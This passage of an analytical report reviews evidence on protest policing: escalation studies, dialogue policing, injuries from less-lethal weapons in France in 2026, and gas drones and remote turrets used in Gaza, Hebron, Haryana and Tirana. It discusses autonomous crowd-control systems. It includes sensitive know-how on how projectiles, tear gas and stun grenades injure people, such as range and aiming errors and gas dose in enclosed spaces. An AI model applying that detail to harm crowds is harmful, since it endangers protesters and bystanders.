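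Real data show that police react in this way, but only partly. *How Police Behavior Shapes Perceptions of Protests* (2025) covers more than 1,000 Black Lives Matter protests between 2014 and 2017. Police were present at two thirds of them, made arrests at 17% and used crowd-control measures, such as riot gear, barricades or tear gas, at 14%. Protests in the evening or on a highway drew more police and more arrests. The recorded features of a protest never explained more than 30% of the variation in the police response. The study attributes much of the rest to police discretion, which surely explains some of it, but threats that officers saw and newspapers did not report could also have played a part.

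### Daily counts from the United States

The protests after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020 produced far more data. ACLED, a research organisation that compiles reports of political violence and protest, counts more than 11,000 demonstrations associated with Black Lives Matter in *A Year of Racial Justice Protests* (2021). According to The Hill's account of an earlier ACLED report, authorities intervened in about a tenth of such protests and used force in roughly half of those interventions. The earlier report concluded that heavy-handed policing "appears to have inflamed tensions", based on the kind of comparison in the table.

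Rodríguez and White (2024), in *An analysis of protesting activity and trauma through mathematical and statistical models*, used the order of events to study the link between police weapons, protests and deaths. They turned ACLED's records from January 2020 to March 2021 into three nationwide daily series: protests, deaths at protests, and protests where police used tear gas, rubber bullets or similar projectiles. They then tested whether the third series helped predict the other two after accounting for their own past values. Each protest where police used these weapons was associated with 22.5 more protests, and with about 0.13 more deaths on the same day and another 0.13 the next day.

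The first number is too large to take literally as the effect of one incident. It comes from comparing weapon use and protests on the same day, and police have more occasions to fire on days with more protests. In a version with two weeks of earlier data, each use was associated with 19 more protests the next day, but national anger could still have caused both. The national totals also do not separate events by location, so gas used in Portland on Monday and a death in Atlanta on Tuesday would contribute to the same association.

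A follow-up draft on White's university website, *Police Use of Force and Protest Dynamics*, uses a larger dataset, the Crowd Counting Consortium's list of 210,186 American protest events from 2017 to December 2024. It fits its models to the days after Floyd's death. Each extra protest at which police used tear gas, pepper spray or another irritant was associated with about 2.5 more reported injuries in the crowd that day, 0.7 more the next day, 0.8 fewer on the third day and 1.2 more on the fourth. Each extra protest at which police used rubber bullets or other projectiles was associated with 1.5 more injured officers five days later. In one version of the model for the number of protests, the coefficient for each use of projectiles is 7, compared with 10 in the earlier study. This association is positive in both datasets, but its size depends heavily on the model.

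The draft acknowledges that causes run both ways. Property damage tended to rise one or two days before police used irritants, and again the day after. Officer injuries both preceded and followed the use of force. The draft calls this a cycle of violence, which the identity account predicts, but two sides who both expected a bad week would produce much the same correlations. The swing from more injuries to fewer and back within four days looks to me like noise, or at least like something no theory of crowds predicted.

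Gaps in the records add to the doubt. About 79% of the entries have no information on injuries, and the Ash Center at Harvard, which hosts the consortium, warns that no dataset of this size can be complete. The police can also affect what observers record as violence. *How Police Behavior Shapes Perceptions of Protests* includes an experiment in which 2,710 Americans read a news story about a march. Half of them also saw a sentence and a picture about armed police behind barricades. On a five-point scale, those readers rated the event 0.15 points more violent and the protesters' intentions 0.21 points more violent, although the protesters did the same things in both versions. The effect was clear among white readers but absent among Black readers, a comparison the researchers had not planned. A system trained on video labeled by people like these may learn to treat a line of riot police as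 a sign of a violent crowd.

### Studies that get closer to cause and effect

Economists often deal with reverse causation by using an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. *Protests and Police Militarization* (Mavridis, Troumpounis and Zanardi, 2022) uses the land area of American counties. A Pentagon programme gives surplus military equipment to local police, and larger counties tend to receive more of it. If area affects protests only through that equipment, comparing large and small counties can show how the equipment affects protests.

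Across 3,110 counties, more military equipment led to more protests in 2020. The model estimates a 14% chance of at least one protest in counties that had received none, though this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A small transfer, at the bottom tenth of what other counties received, would have raised the chance to 51%. But the equipment had no significant effect on whether a county had a violent protest, so these results don't support the view that it provokes violence or the view that it deters it.

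The method depends on an assumption that nobody can fully test. For example, a large county may contain more towns than a small one with the same population, and each town can hold its own march. The study also measures the equipment police had received by 2019, which they may not have used during the protests.

Only random assignment removes reverse causation by design. Police are unlikely to let researchers choose their uniforms at a real demonstration, so Becker, Hartwich and Radke simulated one in virtual reality for *The effect of apparent Police power at demonstrations against right‐wing populism* (2024). Participants in Germany walked on a treadmill among about 150 virtual marchers until a police line stopped them. The researchers randomized whether the officers appeared in ordinary uniforms or with helmets, shields and batons.

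In the first experiment, with 155 participants, riot gear lowered the perceived legitimacy of the police from 4.9 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale. It made people more anxious, but no angrier and no more eager to break through the police line. In the second, with 97 participants, riot gear lowered legitimacy more, from 3.9 to 2.6, and raised interest in resisting from 3.6 to 4.3. But the researchers had broadened the questions about resistance to include chanting at the police and signing a petition against them, which police should not count as disorder. The increase came from people who had previously felt little attachment to the protest movement. That fits the families in the finance-ministry example, though Becker and colleagues warn that the sample is small.

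Evidence from timing is weaker but covers many more protests. *Why Do Some Protests Escalate to Violence?*, from Peace Science Digest, summarises a study by Brandon Ives and Jacob Lewis of 6,036 African protests that began peacefully between 1990 and 2015. The chance that one turned violent was 25% a day after the authorities had repressed another protest in the same district, 20% after a week, 17% after a month and 11% after six months. Spontaneous protests turned violent more often than organised ones, at 21% against 13%. Districts in turmoil will have both more repression and more violence, so the decline over time may partly reflect the turmoil rather than the repression.

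Ives and Lewis also explain the pattern differently from Stott. If peaceful protesters already risk a beating, violence adds little risk, so people inclined to violence join in. Repression would then bring in new people, rather than changing those already there as in Stott's identity account. The two explanations call for different remedies, because better police conduct at later protests may win back the peaceful marchers but will not necessarily send the newcomers home. Researchers cannot distinguish between the explanations by counting violent protests and would have to follow the same individuals from one protest to the next.

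Force can also work in the narrow sense of reducing protest. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) cites a study of apartheid South Africa, which found that repression reduced protest overall.

### Too few police, or police who stand back

On 12 August 2017, white nationalists gathered for a rally in a park in Charlottesville, Virginia, and fought with counter-protesters in the surrounding streets. Officers mostly stayed behind barricades. The city commissioned an independent review from Timothy Heaphy, a former federal prosecutor, who found that police had failed to keep the two sides apart or step in to stop fights. When police finally cleared the park, they pushed the rally-goers towards their opponents. An officer guarding a junction alone left because she feared for her safety, and nobody replaced her, which left only a wooden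 barrier there. A rally-goer later drove down that street into a crowd of counter-protesters, killing Heather Heyer and injuring dozens of others.

The identity account is less useful for understanding days like the one in Charlottesville, because it mainly concerns relations between a crowd and the police, and the most dangerous relationship there was between two crowds. Counter-demonstrations are not rare; ACLED counted more than 750 against Black Lives Matter protests in about a year. A system trained to hold back because intervention provokes people would need to recognise when one group is about to attack another.

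At the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021, too few prepared officers faced one main crowd. Niskanen Center's *Lost in the crowd* describes the police as "nearly helpless" while people stormed the building to stop Congress certifying the presidential election. A joint report by two Senate committees found that intelligence warnings had not reached the officers who needed them, that the Capitol Police had no department-wide plan for the day, and that many officers lacked protective equipment.

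*A critical review of the US Senate examination report* interprets those findings using the social identity account and negotiated management, and points to police units in Sweden, Britain and South Korea that talk to organisers in advance. Such talks might have given the police a better idea of what was coming, but it is harder to see what officers could have offered people who wanted to overturn an election. A facilitation model needs a lawful protest and enough police reserves in case part of the crowd wants something else, and the Portuguese police had both in 2004.

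Neither case is good evidence that more force would generally reduce violence. Governments commission reviews when events go wrong, but not when a thinly policed march ends peacefully, so a designer cannot use these reviews to estimate how often thin policing fails.

A city can also use too much force and do too little to prevent violence during the same protests. The Philadelphia City Controller found that in 2020 the city had used excessive force, including tear gas, and had also failed to deploy its officers in ways that would minimise violence and looting. The Niskanen Center sees the same tendency to both overreact and underreact in federal agencies. A single setting from "soft" to "hard" would therefore be a poor way to control an autonomous system, since Philadelphia would have needed to move it in both directions. Where officers go and whom they act against matter more. In *Practical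 Guidance for Ensuring Peaceful Protests*, Barnes-Proby, Peterson and colleagues (2026) recommend patience and responses aimed at particular behaviour instead of whole crowds. This advice is sensible, but commanders still have to decide when patience has become neglect.

### Dialogue police in Sweden and Britain

Sweden's dialogue police grew out of a failure at the European Union summit in Gothenburg in June 2001. Otto Adang's chapter on the summit in *Managing collective violence around public events* (Schreiber, Putz and colleagues) is subtitled "the dialogue that failed". Officers held talks with activist groups before the summit, but as the American president arrived, police surrounded a school where many activists were staying. The officers who had held the talks had no control over those who surrounded the school. The activists felt betrayed, and during the riots that followed, police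 shot and wounded three people.

Swedish police later made dialogue a permanent speciality. Dialogue officers contact organisers before an event, walk with the crowd without riot gear, and tell commanders how protesters are likely to interpret a planned police action. British forces introduced similar liaison teams after the G20 protests of 2009, during which a newspaper vendor, Ian Tomlinson, died. Police Chief Magazine's *From Crisis to Reform* calls his death the turning point for British public order policing.

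Supporters present the results with some confidence. A British evidence review from the N8 Research Partnership recommends communication and dialogue, and warns that policing based on the old theories of the crowd can create conflict. *Crowd psychology and the politics of co‐production* says research has "repeatedly demonstrated" that police can produce disorder by treating a crowd as uniformly dangerous. It also says this research relied on cooperation with both police and protesters, so the researchers again took part in the reforms they were assessing.

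Reverse causation also biases the evidence on dialogue, this time in its favour. Organisers who want a quiet march are more likely to answer a liaison officer's call, so protests with successful dialogue would turn out more peaceful than the rest even if the call achieved nothing. A fair test, which none of the studies above ran, would compare all the protests where police offered to talk, whether or not anyone accepted, with similar protests where they made no offer.

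Many activists also object to liaison officers because they suspect them of gathering intelligence. Netpol, a British group that monitors the police, argues that the officers do this while presenting themselves as friendly helpers. An officer who chats with marchers for three hours learns their names, friendships and plans. Refusing to chat can also count against people, because strategic incapacitation treats uncooperative protesters as a risk. A 2021 guide to protest policing from the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation reports that many protesters were reluctant to talk even to its researchers, for fear of helping police suppress protests.

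Defenders of liaison officers reply that police will gather information anyway, and that a commander who knows what a crowd wants is less likely to mistake a sit-down for the start of a riot. Without them, commanders depend more on cameras, informants and arrest records. This is a reasonable defence of collecting some information, but not of passing on names or treating silence as suspicious. A force could forbid both and still keep the officers.

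For software, that rule would have to be a constraint on the data. Suppose a liaison officer's form has a box for "organiser declined contact", and a risk model later uses it. As with the football fans' risk scores, harsher policing of groups that declined would affect the result, and the model would raise the score of anyone who exercised the right not to talk.

### How strong the evidence is

The best-supported finding is that people think worse of police in riot gear. It appeared in both randomised experiments, and the Occupy survey is consistent with it. There is also good evidence that police and protesters react to each other over several days, so a system that treats each protest as a separate event relies on a false assumption.

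Indiscriminate force plausibly raises later violence, and studies from Portugal, Hong Kong, Africa and the United States support this. The evidence is only suggestive, because each study has a rival explanation and the one that used an instrumental variable found no effect on violent protests. The evidence for dialogue is even weaker, but failed dialogue usually does less harm than a failed baton charge, which is a reason to try it first. The failures in Charlottesville and Washington show that standing back can be dangerous, but not how often it is.

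Nobody knows how large any of these effects is for a given tactic and crowd. A designer who wants a probability of disorder for each police action will find no reliable value for tear gas at a political march. Police forces could estimate some of the missing values at little risk. At marches they expect to be quiet, they could randomly choose whether the riot unit waits in view or around the corner, and record what happens.

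## What less-lethal weapons do to people: France in autumn 2026

Software that evaluates whether to fire a less-lethal weapon needs an estimate of the harm the shot will do as well as the disorder it might prevent. In France, protests over school funding began at a high school near Paris in mid-September 2026 and spread across the country. Within a few weeks, several teenagers had lost an eye, a hand or part of a jaw. Officers aimed and released the police weapons themselves, and no report of these injuries mentions software in any of the five decisions to use them.

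### The injuries and the official response

*Gruesome injuries throw spotlight on France's policing of high school protests* (Leicester, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes three early cases. In one of them, in Saint-Ouen-l'Aumône, north-west of Paris, an officer fired a tear gas grenade from a launcher directly at a 14-year-old boy and shattered his jaw. The officer said he had acted in "a fraction of a second" to protect a colleague who had exchanged blows with the boy. The prosecutor's office called the shot disproportionate, and the officer faces a preliminary charge that carries up to 15 years in prison.

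A 16-year-old in Tours lost part of his sight, and the prosecutor suspects that a foam round caused the injury. The French radio station RTL reports in *Lycéen éborgné à Tours* (2026) that police fired two such rounds a minute apart. One officer faces a charge of aggravated violence and is barred from carrying the launcher.

The third case, in Lens on 5 October, is harder to judge. A 15-year-old lost a hand in an incident involving a stun grenade. Police sources say he picked it up, which his family denies. Molinié reports in *Manifestations : la suspension des grenades assourdissantes étendue «jusqu'à nouvel ordre»* that prosecutors found the officer had fired the grenade in line with the rules, and that the police inspectorate still has to establish whether the boy touched it. If the prosecutors are right, following the rules for firing this weapon does not always prevent severe injuries.

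More injuries followed on 17 October, when people angry about living costs joined the students and police appeared outnumbered in several places. In Mulhouse, a 17-year-old girl lost the sight of her left eye. Witnesses say a tear gas grenade hit her in the face, according to *À Mulhouse, une jeune de 17 ans perd la vision d’un œil* (Migevant, 2026). *Une information judiciaire ouverte pour trouver l’auteur du tir* (Krempp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation nearly four weeks later to find out who had fired. In Saint-Étienne, a 17-year-old boy lost a hand. He is probably Fares, who lost his right hand that day to a dispersal grenade, a type that throws out pieces of rubber, according to RTL's *À aucun moment je me suis dit que j'allais rentrer sans ma* (2026). Fares says he bears the police no grudge, but his mother wants the officer who threw the grenade put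 on trial.

Sources disagree about whether a police weapon caused one of this autumn's injuries. On 24 October, a metal object pierced the lung of a 43-year-old man in Lyon who had gone out to buy a sandwich. *Grenades assourdissantes* (2026), a statement by the French human rights league (LDH), identifies the object as part of a police grenade. Three weeks before that statement, Lyon Mag's *Lyon : blessé à deux centimètres du cœur* (2026) reported that the first analyses pointed to a homemade incendiary device. Researchers who later compile this autumn's injuries may count the case wrongly if they rely on only one of these sources.

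The number of investigations grew quickly, though the published totals count different things. Leicester reports 18 investigations into suspected police misconduct by 8 October. RTL's *Mains arrachées, éborgnements* (2026) reports at least 20 into mutilating injuries alone by the end of that month. LDH put the total at 182 in late November, three times as many as during the yellow vest movement that began in 2018. An open investigation does not establish that police were at fault.

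Interior minister Laurent Nuñez called police actions proportionate in "almost all cases" and said officers had to step in when protests turned into rioting. On 7 October he suspended the type of stun grenade suspected in Lens, but only at high school protests. LDH says he allowed it again ten days later, but Molinié does not mention this. On 27 November, the national police headquarters suspended 40 mm stun grenades in all operations "until further notice". As Molinié reports it, the order does not cover the foam rounds and tear gas grenades blamed for the injuries in Tours, Saint-Ouen-l'Aumône and Mulhouse.

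### How the weapons injure

ABC News' *What to know about the weapons and tactics* (2026), another Associated Press story, reports that French police carry batons, tear gas, stun grenades and foam-round launchers, and may not use electric stun guns for crowd control. The national police describe their less-lethal weapons as defensive tools for a "graduated and proportionate" response. Whether a response is proportionate depends partly on the weapon's effect on people, which varies a good deal.

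**Rubber and foam projectiles** deter people by causing pain on impact. A projectile's energy rises with the square of its speed, so a round that has lost half its speed to air resistance carries a quarter of its original energy. The rounds are therefore more dangerous at close range, where Physicians for Human Rights found in its 2023 report, *Lethal in Disguise 2*, that some types can penetrate skin much as live ammunition does.

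Firing from further away reduces the round's energy on impact but makes it harder to hit the right part of the body. If the barrel points one degree too high, the round strikes about 17 centimetres above the intended spot at 10 metres, 52 centimetres at 30 metres and 87 centimetres at 50 metres. On an adult, 52 centimetres above the middle of the abdomen is roughly the face. A round averaging 80 metres per second also takes nearly four tenths of a second to travel 30 metres, long enough for the target to duck into its path.

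United Nations guidance says officers should fire these projectiles only at someone who poses an imminent threat, and should aim at the abdomen, never the head, face or neck. It also warns that firing from above or at close range, or bouncing rounds off the ground, can make serious injury more likely. The American practice of bouncing rubber bullets into people's legs goes against this advice, and a machine trained to copy that practice would go against it too.

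**Tear gas** irritates the eyes, skin and airways, but the cartridge that carries it can cause worse injuries. The cartridge is an area weapon when an officer lobs it over a crowd, but a heavy projectile with a metal or hard plastic case when an officer fires it flat, as in Saint-Ouen-l'Aumône. All the tear gas deaths that Physicians for Human Rights found resulted from the impact of a canister.

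The harm from the gas itself depends on the dose, which is roughly its concentration multiplied by the time a person breathes it:

dose ≈ (m / V) · t

Here m is the mass of irritant released, V is the volume of air it mixes with, and t is the time people stay in it. Suppose the irritant from one grenade spreads through 4,500 cubic metres of open street and the wind clears it in a minute. The same grenade in a 300-cubic-metre underpass produces 15 times the concentration. If people need ten minutes to get out, they receive 150 times the dose. Real gas mixes unevenly, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a blocked exit can matter more than a second grenade. A dose that most adults would get over quickly may badly affect a child or someone with asthma.

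**Stun grenades** produce a loud explosion and sometimes a flash. RTL's *160 décibels, portée de 80 mètres, risque de lésions graves* (2026) reports that the type suspended after Lens reaches 160 decibels and has a range of 80 metres. In the open, a blast is about 20 decibels quieter at ten metres than at one metre, so hearing loss is mainly a risk for people nearby. The same is true of the worst blast injuries. Physicians for Human Rights reports amputations, broken bones, burns and deaths from explosions close to people, and warns that metal and plastic parts can fly off as fragments.

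An officer can fire a delay-fuse grenade at an empty patch of street and injure somebody who walks there before it explodes, a problem that bullets do not have. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers three metres between the release of a grenade with a two-second fuse and its explosion. People may also pick the grenade up or kick it away. Some grenades also combine the dangers of two kinds of weapon. The GM2L, which LDH says French police use, releases tear gas with a blast, and dispersal grenades scatter rubber.

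**Water cannon** injure people through the force of the jet or by knocking them over. Physicians for Human Rights lists blindness, head injuries and fractures, and calls the weapon inherently indiscriminate, particularly at long distances. The vehicle's size can also frighten people into a stampede, and the cannon makes it harder for police to talk to the crowd.

### Counting injuries without counting shots

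The largest collection of reported injuries comes from two reviews that Physicians for Human Rights and the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations (INCLO) published in 2016 and 2023. Rohini Haar, an emergency physician, and Scott Reynhout wrote the second. For projectiles and tear gas, they systematically searched the medical literature for reports of injuries. For other weapons, they relied on social media and online news because, according to the two organizations, there was too little medical data. There are therefore no comparable totals for stun grenades or water cannon.

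| | Projectiles | Chemical irritants |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Studies published 2016–2021 | Since 2015 |
| People injured | 2,190 | Over 100,000 |
| Permanently disabled | 945 | No total in the report's summary |
| Killed | At least 12 | At least 14, all by canisters |

Eye injuries made up 1,575, or 65%, of the injuries from projectiles. This is a share of injuries rather than people, since some people had more than one. Metal birdshot, a hunting cartridge that scatters pellets, caused 82% of the injuries, so the totals are a poor guide to the foam rounds that French police fire one at a time. They support a ban on birdshot at protests, because nobody can aim a spray of pellets at one person's abdomen.

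Of the 2,190 people in the projectile studies, 43% suffered a permanent disability. It would be wrong to conclude that a projectile disables 43% of the people it hits. Doctors write up patients who reach a hospital, and eye surgeons write up ruined eyes. Someone who goes home with a bruise rarely appears in a journal. The risk per shot is

risk per shot = people disabled / shots fired

and the reviews supply only the top of the fraction. If police had fired 20,000 shots to produce those 945 disabilities, the risk would be almost 5% per shot. With a million shots, it would be under 0.1%. Nobody knows the real number. Missing cases add an error in the other direction, because many injured people avoid hospitals or live where no researcher is collecting data.

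About 0.5% of people injured by projectiles died, compared with 0.01% of those injured by irritants. Neither percentage measures the harm per use, which a commander needs to know when choosing between the two weapons. One gas grenade can affect several hundred people, and studies of tear gas may count anyone with streaming eyes as injured.

The 2016 review found 1,984 people injured or killed by projectiles in all the literature it covered, fewer than the second review found in six years of publications. The higher count in the second review could reflect more shooting or more studies. The reviews do establish that weapons sold as alternatives to lethal force can permanently injure and kill people, and how this happens. They also express doubt that police can use projectiles at protests both safely and effectively. The injuries support the doubt about safety fairly well, but the doubt about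 effectiveness needs other evidence, because a medical record cannot show what would have happened if the officer had not fired.

### Do they replace something worse?

The main argument for less-lethal weapons is that they give an officer an option between a baton and a pistol. If 50 people with petrol bombs advance on a police line, a foam round may stop one of them at 30 metres, where a baton is useless and a bullet might kill. Distance also protects officers and can prevent a brawl. Even Haar and Reynhout accept that some of these weapons may be justified in some cases. Baton charges are also imprecise, as Albufeira showed.

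The argument assumes that police use the weapons in place of worse force. Suppose that a share p of all uses replaces some worse kind of force with average harm W, and that without the weapon police would have used no force in the remaining cases. If each use of the weapon causes average harm w, it reduces total harm only when

p · W > w

Suppose a gunshot does 100 times as much harm as a foam round, and a baton blow twice as much. The launchers then reduce harm if more than one round in 100 replaces a gunshot. If they replace only baton blows, more than half of all rounds must do so. These ratios are invented, but they show how much the dispute depends on what force the rounds replace. Defenders of the weapons need only a few cases in which an officer really would have used a pistol instead.

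Such cases are hard to find in the French reports. The officer in Saint-Ouen-l'Aumône was responding to a fist fight, and nothing in his account suggests that he would otherwise have shot the boy with a pistol. In Miami, too, rubber bullets often appeared to be a first resort. Patrick Wilcken of Amnesty International told the Associated Press that foam-round launchers came from military training and that police later adapted them for hostage situations. In a hostage situation the alternative is often a gun, but police at a protest may be able to step back ten metres or wait.

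A weapon that works at a distance can also give police new occasions to use force. An officer has to get close to someone to hit them with a baton, but can use a launcher to hurt someone across a square. According to the writer Jean-Marie Godard, France's use of these weapons reflects a wider shift towards keeping officers away from protesters, after governments in the early 2000s moved from community policing to specialised riot units. That distance makes it harder for officers to work as the Portuguese police did in Lisbon.

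After the violent policing of Catalonia's independence referendum in 2017, authorities in Spain replaced rubber-bullet guns with foam-round launchers. Neil Corney of the Omega Research Foundation, who helped draft the United Nations guidance, says that injuries have since declined, and credits training and rules as well as the weapon. This suggests that one less-lethal weapon can be safer than another, though it does not show that either replaces firearms. Corney also says foam rounds can kill in certain circumstances.

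The French suspension could be a better test. If stun grenades had been replacing worse force, police who can no longer fire them should use more baton charges, foam rounds or firearms at comparable protests, and more people should get hurt. If police had mostly been using the grenades on top of other force, injuries should fall. Protests change from week to week, so simply comparing November with December would be misleading, but the police could match events by size, time of day and whether anyone had thrown things before officers used force.

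### What a machine would have to measure

A system that chose its own shots would have to estimate how badly each shot could injure everyone it might hit, weight each injury by its probability, and compare the total with the harm the shot was meant to prevent. Sensors can supply part of the information it would need.

| What the system needs to know | What sensors can measure | What they are likely to miss |
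|---|---|---|
| Range to the target | Distance, quite accurately, with a laser or paired cameras | Where the person will be when the round arrives |
| Who stands behind or beside the target | Visible people, from several camera angles | People hidden by banners, smoke or taller people |
| Exits | Doors and side streets from a map, crowd density from above | A locked gate, or a route people are afraid to take |
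| Wind | Speed and direction at the instrument | Gusts and eddies between buildings |
| Vulnerability | Height and a rough guess at age | Asthma, pregnancy, deafness, a heart condition |
| Imminent threat | A raised arm, or an object in a hand | What the person means to do with it |

The last two rows are the most difficult. In the bottle scene, a camera system might classify a steward with an arm around a thrower as fighting with him, and it could not detect that a woman behind them has asthma. Assigning the crowd an average vulnerability would understate the harm to the most vulnerable people, whom gas hurts most. For unseen people, the safe assumption is that somebody vulnerable is present, which would rule out gas in most enclosed places.

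Better sensors would not supply the missing fraction either. Even if the system knew the range, the wind and everyone's age, it would still need the probability that a foam round fired from that range blinds a person of a given height, which the reviews cannot provide. Laboratory tests on dummies could help with the physics of an impact, but not with how often people duck.

A launcher that can only block a shot needs far less information. A tilt sensor, for example, could block a gas cartridge unless the barrel points well upwards. An officer would still choose the response, aim and pull the trigger. The sensor would probably have stopped the shot in Saint-Ouen-l'Aumône, which the officer fired straight at the boy. Critics could repeat the replacement argument, that an officer whose launcher is blocked in an emergency may reach for a pistol. Police could reduce that risk by fitting the device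 only to gas launchers, since nobody is supposed to use those against an individual attacker. The device would not have helped in Lens if, as the prosecutors concluded, the officer fired the grenade correctly.

A launcher could also record the time, direction and range of each shot, including shots that injured nobody. Foam rounds generally can't be traced to the officer who fired them, so activists have proposed stamping numbers on them, which Corney says would cost little. In Mulhouse, where the prosecutor was still looking for the shooter in November, a log from each launcher might have narrowed the search within hours.

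## Weapons fired from a distance: Gaza, Hebron, Haryana and Tirana

Police and soldiers have used less-lethal weapons on crowds from drones and gun turrets, with the operator well out of reach. They did so at the Gaza fence from 2018, in Hebron from 2022, at the border of the Indian state of Haryana in 2024 and in Tirana, the Albanian capital, on 28 November 2026. As far as outsiders know, a person decided when to fire each time, so the weapons were remotely controlled. Hebron is the only place where software reportedly helped to aim.

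### What was on sale in 2015

Three years before the Gaza drones, *Tear Gassing by Remote Control* (Crowley, 2015) catalogued devices that spread tear gas or pepper spray while their operator stays at a distance. The Israeli company ISPRA had just shown its Cyclone system at a security fair in Paris. The system fits under a drone and carries 12 small munitions, each containing about 33 grams of "pyrotechnic mixture". ISPRA's leaflet did not name the mixture.

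A South African company, Desert Wolf, sold a drone called the Skunk that could carry four paintball barrels for firing pepper balls. Each barrel could fire 20 balls a second, so the drone could empty its 4,000-ball hopper in 50 seconds. One operator could fly several drones in formation. A mining company ordered the first 25. When Crowley asked the South African government about export controls, it replied that Desert Wolf sold the drone without barrels or pepper balls, which buyers added themselves, and that the unarmed drone was too small to need a licence.

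Police in the Indian city of Lucknow had bought five drones that could each carry two kilograms of pepper spray up to a kilometre from the operator. Their chief said the drones could "precisely target the mob" in wind and in congested areas, but precise aim does not determine which people in the mob deserve to be sprayed.

Crowley separated devices that release gas only when a person authorises it from devices that their target sets off. The Intercept's report on his findings mentioned a German machine that releases tear gas when a possible robbery triggers it. That machine is closer to a fully autonomous weapon than anything police are known to have used on a protest.

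Crowley accepted that some remote devices could be useful to police within legal limits. But he warned that governments might gas large peaceful gatherings and that distant operators would hit bystanders. He also warned that armed groups would buy the equipment, armies would use it in war, and the research would help others build fully autonomous weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but allows it for law enforcement in suitable "types and quantities". Crowley complained that nobody had settled which delivery devices this permits.

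The sales material also contains advice on policing, and a police force that followed it would be adopting its supplier's policing model. ISPRA's *Riot Control Drone System* promises that police can react to "rioters and demonstrators at an early stage of the event", from a distance, without direct confrontation and even across a barrier. Negotiated management and facilitation, by contrast, both reserve force for later. A barrier also usually gives police time, because people behind it cannot yet reach anybody.

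### The Gaza fence, 2018

On 30 March 2018, Palestinians began a series of mass demonstrations near the fence between Gaza and Israel, calling for refugees' right to return and an end to the blockade. Many stayed well back, while others burned tyres, threw stones and firebombs, or tried to break through. Israeli forces had tried out tear gas drones there earlier that month and used them repeatedly during the demonstrations.

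Israeli commanders decided to use gas, and operators flew the drones to a chosen spot and released the canisters. No public account describes software choosing the spot or the people under it. The army dropped leaflets warning Gazans to keep away from the fence, but people could not learn from them when a canister was about to fall. According to Palestinian accounts, gas landed among the tents where families had gathered.

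A United Nations commission of inquiry counted 189 Palestinians killed at the demonstrations by the end of the year, 183 of them by live ammunition. Another 6,106 were wounded by live ammunition. The commission also counted 3,098 people injured by bullet fragments, rubber-coated bullets or gas canisters, but that total does not separate injuries from canisters dropped by drones from those fired by launchers. Four Israeli soldiers were injured at the demonstrations.

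Nobody can tell whether the drones in Gaza replaced any rifle shots or only added gas to them, because the snipers kept firing and there is no log of when commanders chose gas over bullets. Yet Gaza should be a favourable case for the claim that less-lethal weapons replace something worse, since the alternative at the fence was a rifle.

Protesters adapted quickly. They used smoke from burning tyres to block the snipers' view, and some brought drones down with slingshots. Gas from the air did not end the demonstrations, which continued into the following year.

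### A turret in Hebron, 2022

In September 2022, the newspaper Haaretz reported that the Israeli army had installed a remotely operated turret at a checkpoint in Hebron, a city in the occupied West Bank where soldiers and Palestinian residents often clash. The turret could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The army said it was testing the system and would not use live ammunition. Two months later, the Associated Press reported similar turrets above al-Aroub, a nearby refugee camp.

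The manufacturer, Smart Shooter, builds aiming systems that use image recognition. According to the company, a soldier always chooses the target and the ammunition and decides whether to fire. The software then follows the target. In general, someone marks a figure on the screen, and the tracker searches each new video frame for the patch that looks most like it and turns the barrel toward that patch.

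This division of work can fail when two young men in dark jackets cross paths, because the tracker can lose the first and follow the second. If the soldier has decided to shoot the first man for throwing a stone, the gun is now aimed at the wrong person. The soldier can still stop the shot, but has to notice the switch on a screen within a second or two, while trusting a system meant to make that check unnecessary.

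The software might also affect when the weapon fires. With Smart Shooter's rifle sights, the user picks a target and squeezes the trigger, and the computer delays the shot until it calculates a hit. The army has not said whether the turret has this feature. If it does, the soldier authorises the shot but the software determines its timing, which is dangerous if the scene changes in between, for example if a child runs into it.

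Accurate tracking helps with a sponge-tipped bullet, which is meant for one person, but much less with tear gas, which spreads over an area. Residents of al-Aroub told the Associated Press that they kept their windows shut and that the turrets had repeatedly filled the camp with gas. In Hebron, the activist Issa Amro said people feared that someone might misuse or hack the weapon. These reports do not describe a warning before each shot or link any particular injury to the Hebron turret, so its safety record is unknown.

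### Farmers at the Haryana border, 2024

In February 2024, farmers from Punjab set out for Delhi to demand guaranteed minimum prices for their crops. Police in Haryana, the state in between, blocked the road with concrete, barbed wire and spikes. On 13 February, at the Shambhu crossing, they fired tear gas at the farmers from the ground and dropped it on them from drones.

The Haryana police gave the order, and their operators flew the drones and released the gas. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that software picked targets. The authorities had banned gatherings and told the farmers not to march, but this was a warning about the whole march, not a particular canister. Police said farmers had thrown stones and attacked the barricades. Farm leaders called the gas unprovoked. They reported dozens of injured marchers, and the police reported about two dozen injured officers. Neither total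 is broken down to show how many injuries the drones caused.

The farmers flew kites to tangle the drones' rotors and put wet sacks over the canisters. Their camp at the border lasted more than a year. On 21 February, a young farmer, Shubhkaran Singh, died of a head wound at another crossing. Reports did not link his death to a drone.

Officials in Punjab objected because the drones had crossed the state line and dropped gas on Punjab's side. An officer on foot would have had to climb over his own barricade to do that. The barricade had limited where the farmers could go and where Haryana's police could easily use force, and the drones removed only the limit on the police.

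### Tirana, 28 November 2026

Albania's protests began in late May 2026 over a luxury resort linked to an investment firm founded by Jared Kushner, the American president's son-in-law. Students joined in September, and the demands grew to include Prime Minister Edi Rama's resignation. On 28 November, the national independence day, thousands gathered in Tirana's Skanderbeg Square.

*Clashes erupt in Albania's capital* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes a protest that began peacefully before small groups of masked demonstrators broke away and smashed ministry windows. Protesters threw rocks and Molotov cocktails, and police pushed them back with tear gas and water cannon.

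That story does not mention drones, and the evidence for them comes mostly from local reports. 24 Orë's *Tymi mbulon sheshin “Skënderbej”, policia hedh gaz lotsjellës nga dronët* (2026) reports that police dropped tear gas from drones towards protesters, who were still in the square at 5 p.m. Gazeta Shqip's *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve?* includes a photograph of a device from a drone that had come down. The device's circuit board is marked "SPECRYS" and "Crystal Grating Technology", with the serial number SN 304. The newspaper connects the name SPECRYS to an Israeli company that a study of Gaza identified as a maker of tear gas drones.

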